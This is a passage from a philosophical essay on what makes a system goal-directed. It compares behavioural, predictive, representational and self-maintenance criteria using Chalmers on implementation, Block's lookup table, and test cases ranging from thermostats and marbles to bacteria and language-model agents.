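The cybernetic theory already required goals to be intrinsic in the organisational sense. According to Tugby, its defenders regard goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property that depends on a system's present mechanism, not on how evolution or an engineer produced it.

This requirement excludes some things, such as a stone used as a doorstop, which has the purpose of holding a door only because of its user. But it doesn't exclude a marble in a bowl, because the bowl's shape and the marble's weight fix where the marble comes to rest, whatever anybody wants. Nor does it exclude a room whose thermostat is stuck on, because the heater and the walls fix the temperature at which the room settles. To exclude these systems, one has to say what kind of organisation counts, as Nagel tried to do with his independence condition. That further condition then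 determines which systems are goal-directed, and calling the goal intrinsic adds nothing to it.

The requirement may also exclude too much. If a sea turtle's goal depends on the earth's magnetic field, as field theorists hold, then the turtle's own organisation does not determine that goal. Drawing the system's boundary to include the field would solve this, but drawing it to include the user would give the doorstop a goal in the same way.

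### Dividing the class or shrinking it

By the self-production criterion, thermostats, missiles and chess engines have only extrinsic goals, but they may still be goal-directed. If extrinsic goals are real goals, the criterion divides goal-directed systems into two groups without reducing their number. The class shrinks to living things and perhaps a few others only if extrinsic goals don't count as real goals.

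*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) applies the distinction to AI. It compares an AI system's aims to the purpose of a bed, which is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Silicon conducts electricity and computers give off heat by their own nature, but people impose aims such as maximising a reward or serving users.

This is a reasonable account of where the aims come from, but it doesn't separate a bed, which does nothing when nobody sleeps in it, from a chess program, which looks for another way to win after losing a piece. Someone who has to deal with both needs a further distinction among systems with extrinsic goals. The obvious candidates are the behavioural, predictive and representational criteria that critics hoped to replace. Without one of them, an extrinsic goal is any goal that somebody attributes to a system, so a stone still has the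 goal of convincing people that it is a rock. The triviality complaint then applies to extrinsic goals just as it did to goals in general.

López-Díaz and Gershenson use the distinction to separate thermostats from cells, because the norms that govern their behaviour have different origins. But they treat intrinsic purpose as one diagnostic feature among several, and deny that it can by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

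The best argument for counting fewer systems as agents is that a goal sets a standard of success. A cold room is bad for the people in it but not for the thermostat, so perhaps only the people have failed to get what they wanted. But people also take on goals from others. A clerk who files letters because her employer tells her to is still trying to file them. A defender of the argument can reply that she has made the goal her own because she wants her wages, and that a thermostat has no such reason. The two do differ in why they pursue their goals, but this doesn't show that the thermostat pursues none.

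Narrowing the class of goal-directed systems also leaves a similarity without a name. Tugby starts by asking what a falcon chasing its prey has in common with a missile chasing an aircraft. The similarity matters in practice, because a pilot has to dodge the missile in the same way whoever set its goal. If "goal-directed" applies only to the falcon, people will need another word, perhaps "target-seeking", for the way both pursue something that moves. They will then have to decide whether a marble is target-seeking, so the dispute about overgeneration will continue under the new word.

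### The system's own causal perspective

Albantakis holds that finding out whether a goal means anything to a system requires understanding what the system is, not what it does. One of her requirements, that a physical mechanism embody the information, doesn't depend on integrated information theory and is plausible on almost any theory. But the forward-only brain meets it too, because its elements switch on and off and their states affect the motors.

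She excludes that brain because it contains no causal unit. This step does need the theory, because there are other ways to identify a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, look for parts that sustain one another.

Evolution supports the feedback criterion only indirectly. For harder tasks, a system needs fewer parts with feedback than without it. This is a reason to expect feedback in evolved creatures, but it gives no reason to think that a system must have feedback to have goals.

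She also uses people as an example, since they experience goals and, on her theory, are integrated. But people also have memories, languages and bodies that maintain themselves, so this example alone cannot show which of these features matters.

Suppose somebody replaces the two linked elements in the integrated brain with a separate pair for each step of a block's fall. Each pair passes signals only to the next pair and to the motors. The copy makes every move the original makes, but no signal runs backwards, so its Φ is zero and the theory implies that it is not a unit that could have goals. Comparing how the two creatures catch blocks would not give someone who doesn't already accept the theory a reason to do so.

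### Can a rock represent a goal?

Representational definitions require a system to have an internal state that stands for an outcome. But examining an internal state on its own does not reveal what it stands for. Albantakis mentions a neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and nothing in those signals identifies her. An investigator therefore has to match internal states with what they represent, and if any way of matching them is acceptable, almost any object can represent almost any goal.

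The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a closely related argument in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Suppose the automaton is a simple heating controller that alternates between state A, "heat", and state B, "wait". Now consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. Let *s*₁ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the range for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. Then define two broader states:

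*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇, and *b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.

The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, which matches the controller's ABABABA. On this mapping, the rock has been running the heating controller for seven minutes. The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

Chalmers replies that the mapping must also hold in circumstances that did not arise. If a system implements a rule that takes it from A to B, it must go from *a* to *b* however it got into *a*. The rock fails because a little extra sunlight at 12:03 could have put it in a state that was neither *a* nor *b*. An automaton may also have rules it never uses in a particular run. A real controller, for example, has a rule for what to do if somebody raises the setting, and Putnam's construction gives no reason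 to expect anything in the rock to correspond to that rule.

Chalmers then shows that an opponent can meet these demands quite easily. The system needs a "clock", a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever state someone sets it to, such as a mark on the rock. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Each dial position gives another series of states, which the opponent can match with the rules that the automaton did not use. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow fixed paths.

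Goal-directed systems respond to inputs, which makes it harder for a trivial system to count as implementing one, but Chalmers finds that requiring the right response to inputs doesn't rule this out either. He compares a device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. Suppose the simple device also has a dial and a memory that makes a separate mark for every input. Each possible sequence of inputs leaves the memory in a different state, so one can match that state with whatever state the prime tester would have reached. The match holds for every possible input, so the simple device counts as implementing the prime tester although it never tests whether a number is prime.

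The same construction works for goals. Suppose the satnav that plays back recorded turns had a recording for every address and road closure. With a dial and a memory of its inputs, one could map its states onto those of a satnav that plans its routes, including the state that represents the destination. A definition that requires a representation but allows any mapping is therefore hardly stricter than one based on behaviour.

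Chalmers's solution is to require that the automaton's state have parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system that can be varied independently. In a satnav that plans, the address and the map are separate, so somebody can change the address without changing the map and get a new route. To fake this, every part would have to store information about all the others. With three parts, each would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No real system could grow that large, although Chalmers admits that an impossibly large one would still meet the requirement.

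Applied to goals, this suggests that a system represents an outcome only if a separate part of it encodes the goal and changing that part would redirect the system's behaviour to match. A working thermostat meets this condition because its dial is such a part, but the rock has no such part.

Chalmers worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move data from place to place. Neural networks raise the same worry, because they often spread a piece of information over many units that also encode other things. Such a network may not count as representing any goals if we require separate regions, but without that requirement we may find "parts" that exist only in our mapping.

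*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this is a practical problem. Researchers can test whether a network runs a certain algorithm by matching the algorithm's variables with activity inside the network. They then replace some of that activity with activity from a different input and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This tests what would happen in other circumstances, as Chalmers requires. But the paper proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the mapping can take any form. In experiments on two tasks, the fit was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights, and the mappings also worked on new data. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different states in every layer, which resembles Chalmers's memory of inputs.

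The paper recommends linear mappings when there is reason to think a network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between a mapping's accuracy and its complexity. Kosoy applied the same fix to utility functions. A goal that an observer can find only with a mapping as complicated as the network itself explains no more than a utility function that copies the policy, so criteria that look inside a system still need to penalise complicated interpretations.

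Chalmers's reply also assumes that what a system would have done matters. Bishop answers him in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, for a limited time, every open system reproduces the states an automaton goes through in a particular run. If consciousness depended only on the states that actually occur, this might be enough to make a rock conscious. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doubted that blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could change the system's experience.

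Whether a system has a goal can depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. In a room that stays cold all night, a working thermostat and one that is stuck on both keep the heater running until morning. Only the working one is regulating the temperature, because it would have turned the heater off if the room had warmed up. Chalmers's reply is therefore more convincing for goals than for consciousness.

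Intrinsic criteria do not settle which goal a system has. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a physically possible system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement more than one, but says that each description is still objectively right or wrong. The thermostat's dial could then represent the goal of a warm room under one correct description and the goal of a warm sensor under another. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that behavioural and mechanistic approaches both have difficulty distinguishing a goal from a more detailed version of it.

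### Block's lookup table

Even if internal criteria raise many of the same difficulties, Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the strongest reason not to rely on behaviour alone. It describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the process with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

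Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Further questioning could not expose it, because its list covers every question anyone could ask in the hour. This makes it a better counterexample than Vaucanson's duck, which would have failed a more careful test.

Block writes about intelligence, but the lookup table that copies a chess engine poses the same problem for goals. He distinguishes a machine's own intelligence from that of its programmers, and compares his machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the man's play belongs to the grandmasters. Similarly, the table moves its rook because the engine, a different system, searched for a winning move before the game began and found that one.

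An obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

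The possibility of a chess machine that only looks up stored moves is a fair objection to the claim that having a goal consists in behaving a certain way. It matters much less when behaviour is used only as a test for goals, because any real machine that plays superbly in almost every position is far too small to have stored all its moves. Its play is therefore good evidence that it works them out somehow.

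Block also considers adding a size condition to the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly and the resources it needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the task. He points out that this is already a condition on internal processing. It is also hard to decide where to draw the line, because human thought may only postpone such growth rather than avoid it. He thinks other counterexamples would still meet the definition, such as a computer that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body.

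The last example is less convincing when applied to goals. A computer that steered a robot by simulating a mouse particle by particle would contain a simulated brain, part of which tracked the cheese. Changing that part could send the robot somewhere else. By the test drawn from Chalmers, the robot could therefore have a goal, unlike the lookup table.

### The test cases compared

The table applies five criteria to the test cases. The behavioural criterion in the second column requires plasticity and persistence but not Nagel's extra condition. An asterisk marks a verdict reached by applying the criterion as stated, and all other verdicts come from people who defend or use the criterion.

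| Test case | Is it plastic and persistent? | Does a goal predict it better than a mechanical rule? | Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? | Does a representation of the outcome control it? | Does it maintain itself, using parts it makes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone rolling downhill | Yes* | No | No* | No* | No* |
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Working thermostat | Yes | Borderline | No | If the dial counts* | No |
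| Thermostat stuck on | Yes* | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Heat-seeking missile | Yes | Borderline* | No* | Doubtful* | No* |
| Bacterium | Yes* | Borderline* | Doubtful* | No* | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes* | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Lookup table for chess | Yes* | Yes* | No* | No* | No* |
| Network that plays Go without looking ahead | Yes* | Yes | No* | Unknown* | No* |
| Language-model agent | Yes* | Yes* | Depends what counts as its policy* | Some evidence | No* |

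Orseau and colleagues give the predictive verdicts on the stone, the thermostat and the Go network. The verdicts under Albantakis's criterion would depend on details of each system's circuits that these descriptions don't specify.

The stone, the marble, the flame and the stuck thermostat meet the requirement of plasticity and persistence but fail the other four criteria. Two of those four can be applied without looking inside the system, by comparing a goal with a mechanical rule or by changing what the system's actions lead to, so critics don't need intrinsic goals to exclude a marble.

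Requiring intrinsic goals makes a clearer difference when comparing the bacterium with the thermostat. Only the self-maintenance criterion clearly favours the bacterium over the thermostat, and it also excludes the missile and every computer program in the table. None of the criteria in the table admits both the bacterium and the missile while excluding the thermostat.

### Requiring both behaviour and mechanism

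A definition can also combine criteria. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* pairs its intervention tests with operational criteria and applies both to a continuum from simple dynamical systems to organisms and language models.

The condition on mechanism need not be very demanding. Block thinks that Martians who behaved just as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. His argument requires only that the behaviour not come from certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored answers. A definition of goal-directedness could likewise exclude lookup tables without requiring agents to plan or have beliefs.

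Suppose a system counts as goal-directed only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent and a separate part determines which outcome it pursues. The thermostat passes, because turning its dial changes the target temperature without changing the heater. The missile passes if a different sensor would make it chase something else. A bacterium probably passes, because it would presumably gather around a different chemical if it had receptors for that one.

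The stuck thermostat fails because its dial has no effect. The lookup table fails because making it play to lose would require rewriting moves throughout the table, whereas an engine that searches may need only one change to how it scores positions. The marble is a harder case, because pressing a new hollow into a soft bowl would change where it comes to rest. But the shape of the bowl both fixes the resting place and pushes the marble toward it, so no separate part sets the goal.

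This combination gives plausible results for most of the test cases. The condition on mechanism also has a justification beyond excluding awkward examples, since engineers can use it to identify which part to change to give the system a different goal. The combination does not satisfy critics who think thermostats are too simple to have goals, and it still relies on a choice about what counts as a separate part.

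Requiring both conditions also makes undergeneration more likely, because a system that fails either one is excluded. A mouse that has lost its sense of smell may still have whatever state normally sends it after cheese, but it wanders at random and fails the behavioural test. Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities offers a way to include it. A paralysed person has no disposition to answer questions aloud but keeps the capacity, because she would answer if her muscles worked. The mouse likewise keeps the capacity to find cheese, because it would do so if its nose worked.

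We then have to decide which repairs to allow. Restoring the mouse's sense of smell seems legitimate, while giving it a new desire for cheese does not. To tell these apart, we need to know which part of the mouse carries the goal, and we identify that part by how it affects the mouse's behaviour. We cannot apply the two conditions entirely separately, because we need each one to specify what the other tests.
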